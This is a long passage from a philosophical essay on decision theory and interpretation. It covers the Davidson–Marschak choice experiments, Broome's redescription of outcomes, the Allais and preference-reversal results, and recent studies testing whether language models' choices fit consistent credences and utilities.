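- "38 or 13" against "31 or 24"
- "31 or 5" against "38 or −6"

If she takes the first gamble on the first card, the utility gap between 13 and 24 cents appears larger for her than the gap between −6 and 5. If she takes the first gamble on the second card, the gap between 31 and 38 appears larger than the gap between 13 and 24. If she takes the first gamble on the third, the gap between −6 and 5 appears larger than the gap between 31 and 38. Anyone who takes the first gamble on all three cards has therefore ranked the gaps in a circle, even though no gamble appears twice.

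Davidson and Marschak never offered the same pair twice. Repeating pairs is the obvious way to measure probabilities of choice, but subjects in a pilot study nearly always repeated their first answer, apparently because they remembered it. Davidson and Marschak relied instead on how often cycles occurred. Seventeen logic students made 319 choices each over three sessions. Someone choosing at random would produce cycles in 25 per cent of the triples. Davidson and Marschak calculated that the figure should be 18.75 per cent under the weak condition and 13.75 per cent under the strong one, assuming, rather arbitrarily, that all permitted combinations of probabilities were equally common.

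The students produced cycles in 272 of 2,584 triples, or 10.5 per cent, so as a group they clearly did not choose at random. The evidence about individual students is much weaker. Davidson and Marschak accepted the weak condition for every student, but their rule had a 24 per cent chance of passing someone who chose at random. The rule required fewer than 17 cycles in each set of 76 triples, and one student did not meet this requirement, with exactly 17 in the test of utility gaps.

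They also compared the theory with two rivals on triples where one possible third choice would complete a cycle. The theory predicts that the student will more often make the other choice, and this was right 81.6 per cent of the time. Predicting that she would take the gamble with the higher average winnings was right 72.2 per cent of the time, and predicting from her general taste for large or small risks was right 69 per cent of the time.

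Cycles also became rarer, falling from 13.4 per cent of triples in the first session to 11.2 per cent in the second and 7.4 per cent in the third. (The text of the report gives 10.5 per cent for the second session, but its counts, 107 cycles in 952 triples, give 11.2.) Because no pair of gambles appeared twice, the students cannot simply have remembered their earlier answers and corrected them. Davidson and Marschak suggested that the students had learned to choose transitively.

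### The same choices again and again

Davidson described a further experiment in "Psychology as Philosophy". Subjects chose between every pair from a small set of options, and repeated these choices in later sessions. The options were too complicated for subjects to remember their earlier choices, and subjects received no winnings until the end. Their choices nevertheless became steadily more transitive, and after six sessions all of them were close to perfectly consistent.

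Davidson concluded that a static theory such as Ramsey's could not predict choices accurately even under the most careful control, because making choices altered later ones. To his surprise, the cycles almost disappeared when he combined all of a subject's choices and took the option chosen more often in each pair as the preferred one. It seemed to him that the subjects had had consistent values from the start, and that their choices had come to express these values better. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

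His first conclusion follows if we count each single choice as revealing a fixed preference. A theory with fixed probabilities of choice cannot explain why cycles become rarer either. But the results do not refute fixed preferences, because a person might want the same things throughout and make fewer mistakes as she gets used to the task. We would then need to change the rule that connects preferences with choices, but could keep the theory of preference.

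The combined choices are weaker evidence than they look for Davidson's claim that the values were there from the start. Suppose someone has a stable ranking of three options and makes each choice in line with it 80 per cent of the time. She will produce a cycle in 16 per cent of single sessions. If we take the majority of her choices over five sessions, the figure drops to about 5.5 per cent, although nothing about her has changed. Stable values would therefore explain the result. But the combined choices could also look consistent if she had no settled ranking at first and formed one by the third session, because the later sessions would outnumber the earlier ones. Testing between these explanations would require combining only the early sessions and checking whether they already agreed with her final ranking. Davidson's short account gives no such comparison, so his claim remains a conjecture.

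Most of the 1954 subjects' preferences were unchanged when they were retested weeks later, which supports the view that preferences are stable. But those subjects faced simple gambles, and the experimenters had already excluded the four people whose choices did not fit.

### What later experimenters kept

The Stanford method had trouble with prizes other than money. Moscati reports that in 1955 Davidson and Suppes tried to measure how much seven music students valued various classical records. The students' choices contained so many cycles that even ranking the records was hard, probably because most of the records seemed too similar. Money avoids this problem because everyone prefers more of it and an experimenter can vary it by a cent.

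Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whose *Games and Decisions* (1957) became a standard work, called the 1954 experiment the most elegant in the area but doubted that its measurements would apply outside the laboratory. Economists then largely lost interest. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Marschak measured utility by asking two Yale students for the lowest price at which they would sell various gambles. These students' answers also fit expected utility theory better as they became familiar with the task.

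Practice does not remove every cycle. In 1969 Amos Tversky offered selected students gambles in which the chance of winning rose slightly as the prize fell. Several of them repeatedly made cyclical choices, apparently because they ignored the small differences in odds between neighbouring gambles but not the large difference between the first and last. Cycles this regular are hard to dismiss as random mistakes. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1979 paper on prospect theory cited both the Harvard and the Stanford experiments. Central to their theory was the distorted weighing of probabilities, which the Stanford experimenters had designed their die to avoid.

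In 1996 Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published the *trade-off method*, which also finds amounts equally spaced in utility. A subject might be indifferent between "$20 if E, $1 if not" and "$10 if E, $5 if not", and also between "$35 if E, $1 if not" and "$20 if E, $5 if not". In both cases the gain if E happens balances the loss of having $1 instead of $5 if it does not. The steps from $10 to $20 and from $20 to $35 are therefore equal in utility, whatever weight the subject gives to E. The method needs no event with a credence of one half, and so no special die, but each answer still determines the next question, so an early mistake affects all the later amounts.

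## Redescribing options to remove an inconsistency

An interpreter who finds a circle in someone's preferences can always remove it by counting one of the options as two. Davidson's tenant did this when he said that he preferred the small house to the large one only when the medium one was not on offer. This redescription is sometimes plainly right, but because it is always available, it threatens every test in which choices are supposed to count against a theory.

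The standard example comes from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) and "Can a Humean be moderate?" (1993). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home when he could have gone climbing would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains seems to him cultured, not cowardly.

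No utilities fit Maurice's preferences as they stand, although each of them makes sense. The usual remedy, which Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, examines at length, is to count staying at home as two outcomes. Maurice then has a single ranking, from best to worst:

1. home, without having turned down the mountains
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, after turning down the mountains

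### The emptiness problem

This remedy works whether or not cowardice is involved. Suppose we know only that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. We can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", and put the first above B and the second below C. If we label every option with its alternatives, no option appears in two different choices. Preferences can then never violate transitivity, because it applies only when the same option appears in more than one preference.

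Broome saw that transitivity would be an empty requirement if options could be split without limit. Likewise, the shopper's fruit purchases on Monday and Tuesday fitted no utility function, but they do fit one if Monday's apples and Tuesday's apples count as different goods. So would any other purchases she might have made.

Filipović describes an investor, Herb, who says he wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. We can split "Fiat" into two options according to the alternative, as we did with "home", but the result looks like a restatement of his circular preferences. An interpreter who accepts Maurice's distinction therefore needs a reason to reject Herb's.

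### Regret and the Allais gambles

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate expected utility theory. The table shows a version with the prizes given in Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
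| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. Most also prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and D's prize is five times as large. If we write u for utility and cancel what the two gambles in each pair have in common, the first preference requires

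0.11u($500,000) > 0.10u($2,500,000) + 0.01u($0),

and the second requires the opposite. The choices violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, on which an outcome that two options share should make no difference to the choice between them. A and B share the last column of the table, and so do C and D.

Zilhão thinks that experiments like these, together with Tversky's on circular preferences, should have settled that the theory does not describe how people choose. A defender can answer that winning nothing with B is worse than winning nothing with D, because anyone who chose B gave up a certain $500,000. The defender would then count these as two different outcomes, "nothing" and "nothing after giving up a certain $500,000".

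We can work out how bad the second outcome would have to be. Suppose we infer from a woman's other choices that her utilities are 0 for nothing, 10 for $500,000 and 12 for $2,500,000. Then C is worth 1.1 and D is worth 1.2, so she prefers D. A is worth 10. If x is the utility of winning nothing after giving up a certain $500,000, B is worth 1.2 + 8.9 + 0.01x, so she prefers A to B only if x is below −10. Regret would then have to lower her utility by more than winning $500,000 would raise it.

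That affects her other choices. Suppose we offer her a certain $500,000 or a 90 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Without regret the gamble would be worth 10.8 and she would take it, but regret lowers its value to less than 9.8, so she should refuse. If she takes it, this redescription fails.

The explanation also depends on what she regrets. If she regrets missing what the other gamble would have paid on the same ticket, the redescription does not explain her choices, because that regret is the same in both pairs. Someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 misses the $500,000 that C would have paid, just as someone who chooses B misses the $500,000 that A would have paid. B also compares with A as D compares with C on tickets 2 to 11, and on tickets 12 to 100 there is nothing to regret in either pair. Regret of this kind can explain the Allais choices only if separate draws decide the gambles.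 Regret at giving up a certainty can explain them in both set-ups.

Economists have built such feelings into the theory. Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, add terms for regret and disappointment. They find that these terms fit the Allais pattern only if the regret function curves upwards and the disappointment function curves downwards. Evidence from other choices could show that the functions curve the wrong way, so this explanation is much easier to refute than one that simply attaches the word "regret" to an outcome.

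Savage removed the inconsistency by changing a preference rather than redescribing the options. In a passage of his 1954 book, later reprinted as *Allais's paradox*, he admitted that he had at first preferred A to B and D to C. When he arranged the prizes by ticket number, as in the table, he decided that his preference for D had been a mistake. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2020) examines how this correction worked. But in 1974 Slovic and Tversky found that most people who made the Allais choices kept to them after reading an argument like Savage's. Perhaps they cared about regret, or weighed probabilities in the distorted way that prospect theory describes.

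### The guest and the last apple

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave a case in which the distinction seems reasonable. A guest who finds one apple left in the bowl takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If there are two apples, he takes one. Adding an apple makes him switch from taking nothing to taking an apple, although he could have done either before. Standard theories of choice also forbid this kind of switch.

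Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives a version in which the preferences form a circle. You take one of two pieces of fruit, and your host gets the other. You choose a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples, you politely take the small one. The circle disappears if we count taking the big apple and leaving your host an orange as a different option from taking the big apple and leaving her the small one.

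In another of Sen's examples, the list of options is evidence. A man is happy to have tea at an acquaintance's house, but if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, he goes home. He has learned something about his host from the offer. His taste for tea has not changed, and he may have no view about tea served near cocaine. Here an interpreter should revise the beliefs they ascribe to him before splitting any outcomes.

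Sen concluded in "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993) that choices on their own can be neither consistent nor inconsistent. If a guest takes an apple on one occasion and leaves it on another, his acts don't contradict each other as two statements can. They conflict only in relation to something else, such as what he wants or which manners he observes. This seems right, and an interpreter can accept it and still test hypotheses against behaviour. The guest's acts conflict with the hypothesis that he cares only about fruit, so they are evidence against it.

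### When two options are different

Broome answers the emptiness problem with a rule that two outcomes count as distinct exactly when some difference between them would make it rational to prefer one of them. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. We could get the same result by allowing any distinction but requiring people to be indifferent between outcomes that differ in no justifier. Maurice has a justifier if it really is cowardly to stay at home after refusing the mountains, but Herb has none, since Fiat shares pay the same whatever else was on offer.

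The rule can allow differences that lie only in the past. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. Expected utility theory seems to forbid this, because the value of the toss is an average of the values of its two results and cannot be higher than both. It also seems that after the toss she should want to toss again. But she hands over the treat, because for her a child's getting it after a fair toss is a different outcome from the child's getting it without one. *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* examines whether describing outcomes this way fits the idea that a rational agent considers only what lies ahead.

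Other differences are harder to judge. A person might care about the chance they had of winning, apart from whether they won. Stefánsson and Bradley, in *How Valuable are Chances?*, prove that if rational people must be indifferent to such chances, and must match their credences to the chances they know, then they must value gambles by the probability-weighted average of the prizes. So anyone who defends the Allais choices as rational, and accepts the principle about credences, has to say that it can be rational to care about chances. We can apply Broome's rule only after deciding whether it is.

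Filipović illustrates this difficulty with a different Maurice, who would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home. This Maurice thinks it would be silly to refuse a trip to the mountains and then watch them on television. On Broome's view, feeling silly is a justifier if it makes the outcome better or worse. Filipović objects that we cannot tell whether it does without first deciding whether it is rational to distinguish the outcomes. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is unclear why Herb's hatred is not. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez raises a related worry about treating decision theory as a theory of which outcomes are better. According to a review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality*, he argues that we cannot use the betterness relation in practical reasoning.

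An interpreter has a more basic reason to hesitate. She wants to find out what Maurice prefers, and he may care about something that it is not rational to care about. If he avoids every hotel room numbered 13, then rooms 12 and 13 are different options for him, and describing them as the same option will make his choices look erratic.

The alternative is to count options as different whenever the agent cares about the difference. Savage seems to have had this in mind when he required a description to "leave no relevant aspect undescribed". Mamou defends this view, and argues that decision theory assumes a complete description and can't be used to judge whether that description is right. We need a separate theory for that, because otherwise we couldn't tell whether a person had broken a requirement or we had described the options badly.

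Redescribing Maurice's options in terms of cowardice explains his circle of preferences only if we have evidence, besides the circle itself, that he cares about cowardice. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because we infer what he cares about from the same choices we are trying to explain. He may have said years ago that he cares about cowardice, or he may dive off high boards he is afraid of whenever somebody offers him the chance.

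James Dreier proposed one source of further evidence in *Rational preference* (1996). If Maurice's four-part ranking is genuine, he must prefer staying at home, without having turned down the mountains, over going mountaineering. He can never face this choice, since choosing home over the mountains means turning the mountains down. But Dreier thinks Maurice can imagine the two options and say which he likes better. If he says the mountains, his preferences are still circular, and they are irrational if he had not noticed the circle or doesn't care what he is turning down.

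Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, whose preferences form the same circle for a different reason. She prefers skiing to staying at home and Rome to skiing, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She does not prefer home to the mountains under any description, so she fails the test that Maurice passes. This shows only that we must split the right option, which in her case is Rome. We should ask whether she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying at home.

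Filipović's better objection is that Herb might sincerely report all the imaginary preferences the test requires, and his circular preferences would look no more sensible. Dreier's test does keep transitivity from being empty, since people can fail it. But it moves the requirement from what people choose to what they say about choices they could never face, so an interpreter who can observe only choices cannot apply it.

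Philip Pettit (1991) suggested that we want options because of their properties. A man may want to go to the cinema because he likes films, but also want not to go because it would disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him. Pettit thinks that decision theory has to borrow an account of these properties from our everyday understanding of people. Mamou finds his case for this unconvincing, but the focus on properties is useful to an interpreter because the same property can appear in many choices. Many options besides staying at home can be cowardly, for example, whereas the property of being a Fiat share offered next to a Volkswagen share appears in only one comparison.

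In Franz Dietrich and Christian List's formal model of this idea, an agent has a fixed ranking of bundles of properties, and the context affects her choice in two ways. It determines some of an option's properties, such as being the last apple in the bowl. It can also change which properties motivate her, as when a shopper thinks about her health only after seeing a poster. Because properties recur in new combinations, the model can predict choices in contexts nobody has observed. If you take a big apple only when it doesn't leave your host a smaller one, you should take a big apple from a bowl that holds two. But if an interpreter could suppose that different properties motivated the agent in each context, he could again fit any choices.

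### Whether consistency needs a limit on what people can want

David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Broome calls someone who thinks no preferences are irrational, even in combination, an *extreme Humean*. A *moderate Humean* agrees that no single preference is irrational, but holds that some combinations are. Many decision theorists take this position, since their axioms restrict only combinations of preferences.

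Broome argues that the moderate position collapses because a requirement of consistency restricts people's choices only if we add a substantive limit on what they may rationally want. If people may draw any distinction between options, every pattern of choices is transitive under some description, so transitivity forbids nothing. To give it any force, we must say that some differences are not worth caring about. But then a person who does care about one of them, and prefers a Fiat next to a Renault over a Fiat next to a Volkswagen, has a preference that is irrational in itself, and a Humean cannot accept that.

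The Humean can reply that whether Maurice cares about a difference is a fact about Maurice. His choices are consistent if he does, and otherwise his preferences are circular and he is irrational, which we can say without criticising any single preference. On this reply, transitivity still rules out choosing in a circle while not caring about any difference that would break the circle.

Filipović doubts that this excludes much. Anyone with circular preferences ranks the same option differently in different comparisons, and will usually have some reason for it. But people can choose in circles without any such reason. Tversky's students ignored small differences in the odds. When he interviewed them afterwards, most said that people's choices should be transitive, and some could hardly believe that their own had not been. They did not claim that a gamble became a different option when it was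 compared with a different gamble.

Broome is right that transitivity cannot be tested without some limit on how finely we may describe the options. But an interpreter can base that limit on what the person cares about, rather than on a theory of what it is rational to want, if there is evidence of those concerns apart from the circular preferences. Where such evidence is scarce, the interpreter still needs Broome's kind of limit, because he has to guess which differences matter to the person, and he will guess cowardice before he guesses the position of a share on a list. The limit is then a fallible assumption about people, which enough evidence could overturn. If Herb consistently shunned whatever stood next to a German product, we would have to admit that he cared about that.

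Filipović himself would give up finer descriptions and accept that transitivity is not a requirement in every domain. It might govern choices between investments, for instance, but not choices that involve courage or manners. Herb would then still count as irrational, and Maurice would not. But this makes it harder to measure desires, because there are no utilities to find in domains where preferences may be circular. With the finer description, we can still assign numbers to Maurice's desires.

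### When bids and choices disagree

*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports a result that redescription helps much less with. In three experiments, people chose between two bets and later priced each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning, and the other offered a larger prize. For example, the first might offer a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, with a loss of $1 otherwise, and the second an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with a loss of $1.50 otherwise. On average these pay almost the same, about $3.86 and $3.85.

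People often chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize. Suppose a woman prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5. If each price is the sum she values as much as the bet, and she prefers more money to less, she ranks the riskier bet higher. But she chose the safer one. A trader could sell her the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, and then buy that from her for $3.50. She would be $1.50 poorer and have no bet.

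Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals both when people stated selling prices and when they stated buying prices. They also varied whether people played the bets for real money or received an hourly wage. Haggling is not a good explanation of these reversals, because it should raise selling prices above what a bet is worth to people and lower buying prices below it.

We could still split the riskier bet into "the bet when I am choosing" and "the bet when I am pricing", but the prizes and the odds are the same in both cases. Maurice can say why staying at home is worse after refusing the mountains, whereas it is hard to see why being asked for the price of a bet would make the bet better.

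Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people arrive at their answers. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. When she chooses between two bets, she has no such starting point, so the size of the prize has less influence. If people adjust too little, they should overprice bets with large prizes, and most reversals should go in one direction. Splitting the bet into two options does not predict a direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic say one need not call this behaviour irrational, but that it casts doubt on expected utility as a description of how people decide.

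Part of the problem for an interpreter is the theory's empirical interpretation, because if choices and prices disagree, at most one of them can reveal a fixed preference. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak measured utility by asking for prices, and they might have found different utilities if they had asked for choices, as the Stanford experimenters did.

### Fixing the description in advance

Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A may have made an error, changed their mind, or seen a difference between options that the interpreter's description leaves out. Because decision theory describes preferences at a single time, an interpreter can also always explain the inconsistency as a change of mind. To separate these explanations, the interpreter should state before the next choices which differences between options will count, and then check whether that description predicts them.

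The interpreter might write down that staying at home counts as a different outcome for Maurice whenever he could have gone climbing. If home, Rome and the mountains are all on offer, staying at home would then be cowardly and come last, so the description predicts that Maurice will choose Rome. If he stays at home, the description was wrong. The interpreter might then try a narrower one, on which staying at home is cowardly only when climbing is the sole alternative, but he would have to test that on further choices. He could also offer Maurice a different frightening trip, such as a dive among sharks, and expect him to prefer it to staying at home.

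If Maurice changed his mind and stopped being afraid of mountains between his second choice and his third, he should now choose them over Rome too, which the interpreter can check by repeating the earlier choice. If instead one answer was a slip, his preferences should usually stop being circular when he repeats all three choices, and he will probably withdraw the answer when he sees the conflict, as Savage did. Withdrawing the answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who gives way to an argument may be forming a new preference on the spot. Repetition also fails to expose a systematic error. The woman with the two bets might reverse her preference every time, and the interpreter can identify her error by seeing that it depends on how the question is put.

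Herb's description doesn't predict what he would do if offered all three shares at once, or how he would treat a company he has not yet considered. He may be telling the truth about his feelings, but his three choices are no evidence that he is. Each new distinction the interpreter allows lets more patterns of choice fit, so a good fit becomes weaker evidence for the interpretation, and an interpreter who needs three new distinctions to explain three choices has only listed the choices.

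The rule can be too strict. An interpreter who fixes a coarse description before he knows much about a person will record some of the distinctions she really makes as errors. He can correct this by using one set of choices to find the distinctions and another to test them. He can also ask Maurice, but he then has to decide whether "I didn't want to be a coward" was Maurice's reason at the time or one he thought of afterwards.

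## Whether language models' choices fit a consistent set of attitudes

A language model will answer thousands of questions like the ones about Rome and the mountains, whereas Maurice would soon tire of them. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and companies usually train it further to reply as a helpful assistant. Researchers can ask each question in a new conversation, so the model has no record of its earlier answers. With some models, they can also read the numerical scores behind each answer. Several groups have used these advantages to test whether a model's choices fit a single set of credences or utilities. The significance of a good fit depends on whether a model can have beliefs and desires.

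### Davidson's conditions for a thinking machine

Davidson did not rule out thinking machines merely because people had built them. In "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation", two essays from 1990, he applied the same condition to machines as to people, that anything with one thought must have many others connected with it. A simple chess program has no beliefs about games, opponents or prizes, so there is little to make its state a desire to win rather than a tendency to produce good moves. A language model does better on this condition, since it can answer questions about all these things, and its answers are usually consistent with one another.

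A thinking machine must also have the right causal history with the things it thinks about. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical copy of him, which walks to his house and seems to recognise his friends. He denied that the copy would mean anything by "house", because it had never learned the word.

A language model has a history, but mostly one of dealings with text. Its use of "rain" depends on rain only through people who saw rain and wrote about it. That may be enough for the word to refer to rain, since people can refer to Shakespeare without having met him. According to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Mandelkern and Linzen think the answer depends on whether language models belong to our speech community. Davidson's requirement looks stricter,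 because he wanted the examiner in Turing's test to observe what in the shared world prompts the machine's words. A model that receives only text produces its words in response to other words. Models that take in pictures or operate software have more contact with the world.

Davidson also held that knowing a machine's program is not enough to know what the machine thinks. Someone could know every instruction and predict every output without knowing whether any state of the machine was a belief about rain. His reason is that we assign contents to attitudes by making sense of the whole pattern they form, and no definition in the vocabulary of programs can replace that. Behaviourist definitions of belief failed for the same reason.

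### What would count as evidence

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks language models are a cultural technology. Like a library or a printing press, they pass on what people have written without having ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald defend much of this view, arguing that even a completely new sentence from a model can inherit its meaning from the human texts in the training data, much as a photocopy does from the original.

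But they also describe a case that the view handles badly. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Marion Starlight is evidently Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier texts.

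The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. Interpretationists hold that having attitudes is just behaving in ways that attitudes explain well, so for them the case is direct evidence that the model has attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald add that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

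A defender of the library view could answer that the reader supplies the reference. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising reply, but a reader can make equally good sense of marks the wind leaves in sand, and those marks mean nothing. In any case, one successful episode is weak evidence. The supposed intention explains little unless the model keeps to Robespierre when asked many further questions, and checking whether it does is itself a test of consistency.

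Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system with no perceptual contact with the things people talk about cannot learn this relation from text. On their view, fluent text is not evidence of understanding, however much of it a system produces. In "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein conclude that language models have internal representations, but that the evidence on whether they have stable dispositions to act is inconclusive. Consistent choices would be relevant to that second question.

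In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes reading a system's attitudes from its internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour. His long-term aim is *thought logging*, in which one system lists another's attitudes as they change. A log might record the goal of winning a chess game, then a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. He decides what an internal state is about by looking at what normally causes it and what it affects.

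Some experiments use both kinds of evidence. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a small program to tell from the network's internal activity whether a given square held a black tile. When they altered the activity to correspond to a white tile there, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The result of a similar experiment on a language model was less clear. Researchers changed the model's internal numbers so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not continue the words "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, so the changed state has so few of the right connections that it can hardly be the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

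Chalmers's proposal is closer to Lewis's view than to Davidson's, since Lewis let the interpreter of Karl use every physical fact about him. It also conflicts less with Davidson's claim about programs than it seems to. Chalmers grants that we would need facts about the environment as well as a theory of what gives states their contents, and that nobody has a complete theory yet. Until somebody does, a researcher labelling a model's internal state has to rely partly on interpreting what the model says and does.

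### Models that must do the tasks they choose

Most early studies asked models to state preferences between outcomes they would never face. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had twenty models from ten companies choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. Each model made 900 choices between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, 900 between questions to answer and 720 between pieces of professional work from various occupations.

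The models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. They nearly always preferred questions written to elicit the sort of text that models produce when they can write about anything. This last preference may come from the same disposition as the free writing itself, since a model that tends to write about memory and attention when it can choose any topic may, for the same reason, pick a question that leads to those topics.

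In experiments on people, real stakes encourage careful answers because people care what they receive. Here the stake is which task the model does, so the design gives it a reason to choose carefully only if it already cares about that. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

To measure consistency, the researchers counted circular choices among triples of questions or tasks. They offered each model every pair within twenty sets of ten questions, which gives 2,400 triples. They also measured each model's capability by an index of its results on standard tests. More capable models tended to make fewer circular choices among the questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the rate of circular choices.

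Part of this trend comes from *position bias*, a tendency to pick an option because it comes first or second. If the experimenter orders each pair at random, a model that always picks the first option will choose as randomly as a coin toss and produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Some models were nearly this biased. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two occupational tasks by odds of about 257 to 1. Mistral Large tended to pick the second of two questions but the first of two tasks.

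When Wang and colleagues left out the strongly biased models, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60 among fourteen models. For occupational tasks it fell to −0.25 among thirteen, which could easily be chance. They prefer the results with every model included, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That standard is right for judging whether a trader could exploit the model, but less suitable for finding out what the model prefers. A habit of picking the first option can produce cycles even when the model has no circular desires, just as a rod that slips during measurement can make lengths seem intransitive.

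### Reading preferences from output scores

Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between two investments after reading each one's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. A language model gives every possible next word or symbol a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. If "A" scores 2 higher than "B", the odds of A over B are about 7.4 to 1. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly for the seven models whose developers publish the models' internal numbers. For the other five, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. They treat the scores as utilities and the randomness in the answer as noise.

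Under this interpretation, only comparisons between questions can violate transitivity, because the scores within a single question are numbers and so are always ordered. For each of the seven models, 1,080 prompts tested whether a model that ranked one investment above a second, and the second above a third, also ranked the first above the third. Depending on the model, it did so in 86 to 100 per cent of such chains, compared with 50 per cent for a random chooser. (The article's text gives a minimum of 0.957, but its table has 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.) Every model also preferred an investment with a higher return and a lower risk.

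They obtained these results after asking each question in both orders and averaging, which cancels out position bias. The bias was often extreme. When A and B were the same investment, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means giving each label equal probability and 0 means being certain to pick one label. Buchanan and Foster reply that this does no economic harm, because the investor gets the same thing either way. But a single answer is still a poor guide to a model's preference. Under their empirical interpretation, the preference is an average over the two orders.

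The transitivity test is also fairly easy to pass. Each option consists of two numbers, so any fixed rule for trading return against risk will pass. A harder test added a third investment that was worse than both of the others, which should leave the odds between the original two unchanged. Scores ran from 0.92 to 0.12, and the lowest corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds. Such a change need not reverse the ranking, so the models were more consistent about which investment they preferred than about how strongly they preferred it.

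The experiment limited each answer to a single token, so none of these models reasoned before answering. The results may therefore be weak evidence about models that reason first. In the study by Wang and colleagues, models that reasoned before choosing had smaller position biases on average.

### Separating a model's probabilities from its costs

The umbrella problem arises for models too, since a choice under uncertainty depends on both credences and utilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to separate the two in four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one that reasoned at length and one that reasoned very little. The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient had the condition, and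 in a separate conversation asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

They then looked for the penalties that best explained the decisions. Suppose a false alarm has a penalty of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 1 − p and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 4p. The model should therefore diagnose when p is above 0.5, rule the illness out when p is below 0.125, and defer in between. Different penalties would change these thresholds.

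The best-fitting costs, combined with the stated probabilities, matched between 61 and 82 per cent of each model's decisions. The costs that the models reported matched far fewer. The higher figures need some caution because Yamin and colleagues fitted the costs to those same decisions, and because in some tasks a model almost always deferred. A very low cost of deferring explains such a policy perfectly, but a model would need little consistency to follow it.

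When the prompt included the probability that the model had stated earlier, the match rose to between 85 and 100 per cent. But the costs implied by the decisions also changed, as if deferring now had a higher cost. If credences and utilities were separate, learning a probability should change only the credence. Yamin and colleagues tested this by giving the models well-founded probabilities and predicting how much the decisions would improve if the costs stayed fixed. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26 with fixed costs and 0.75 when the costs could change too. So their method describes the models' decisions fairly well within each kind of prompt, but it does not find one set of costs for a model that holds across both.

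These results depend on whether the model acts on the probabilities it states. Yamin and colleagues added random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average, and the main cost estimates changed by at most 2.5 per cent. They also used a test from their earlier work. If a model gives every patient in a group the same 30 per cent probability of illness, but the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than the rest, its decisions must reflect information that the stated probability leaves out. Probabilities given in answer to a simple question did well on this test, and better than those given alongside instructions about costs.

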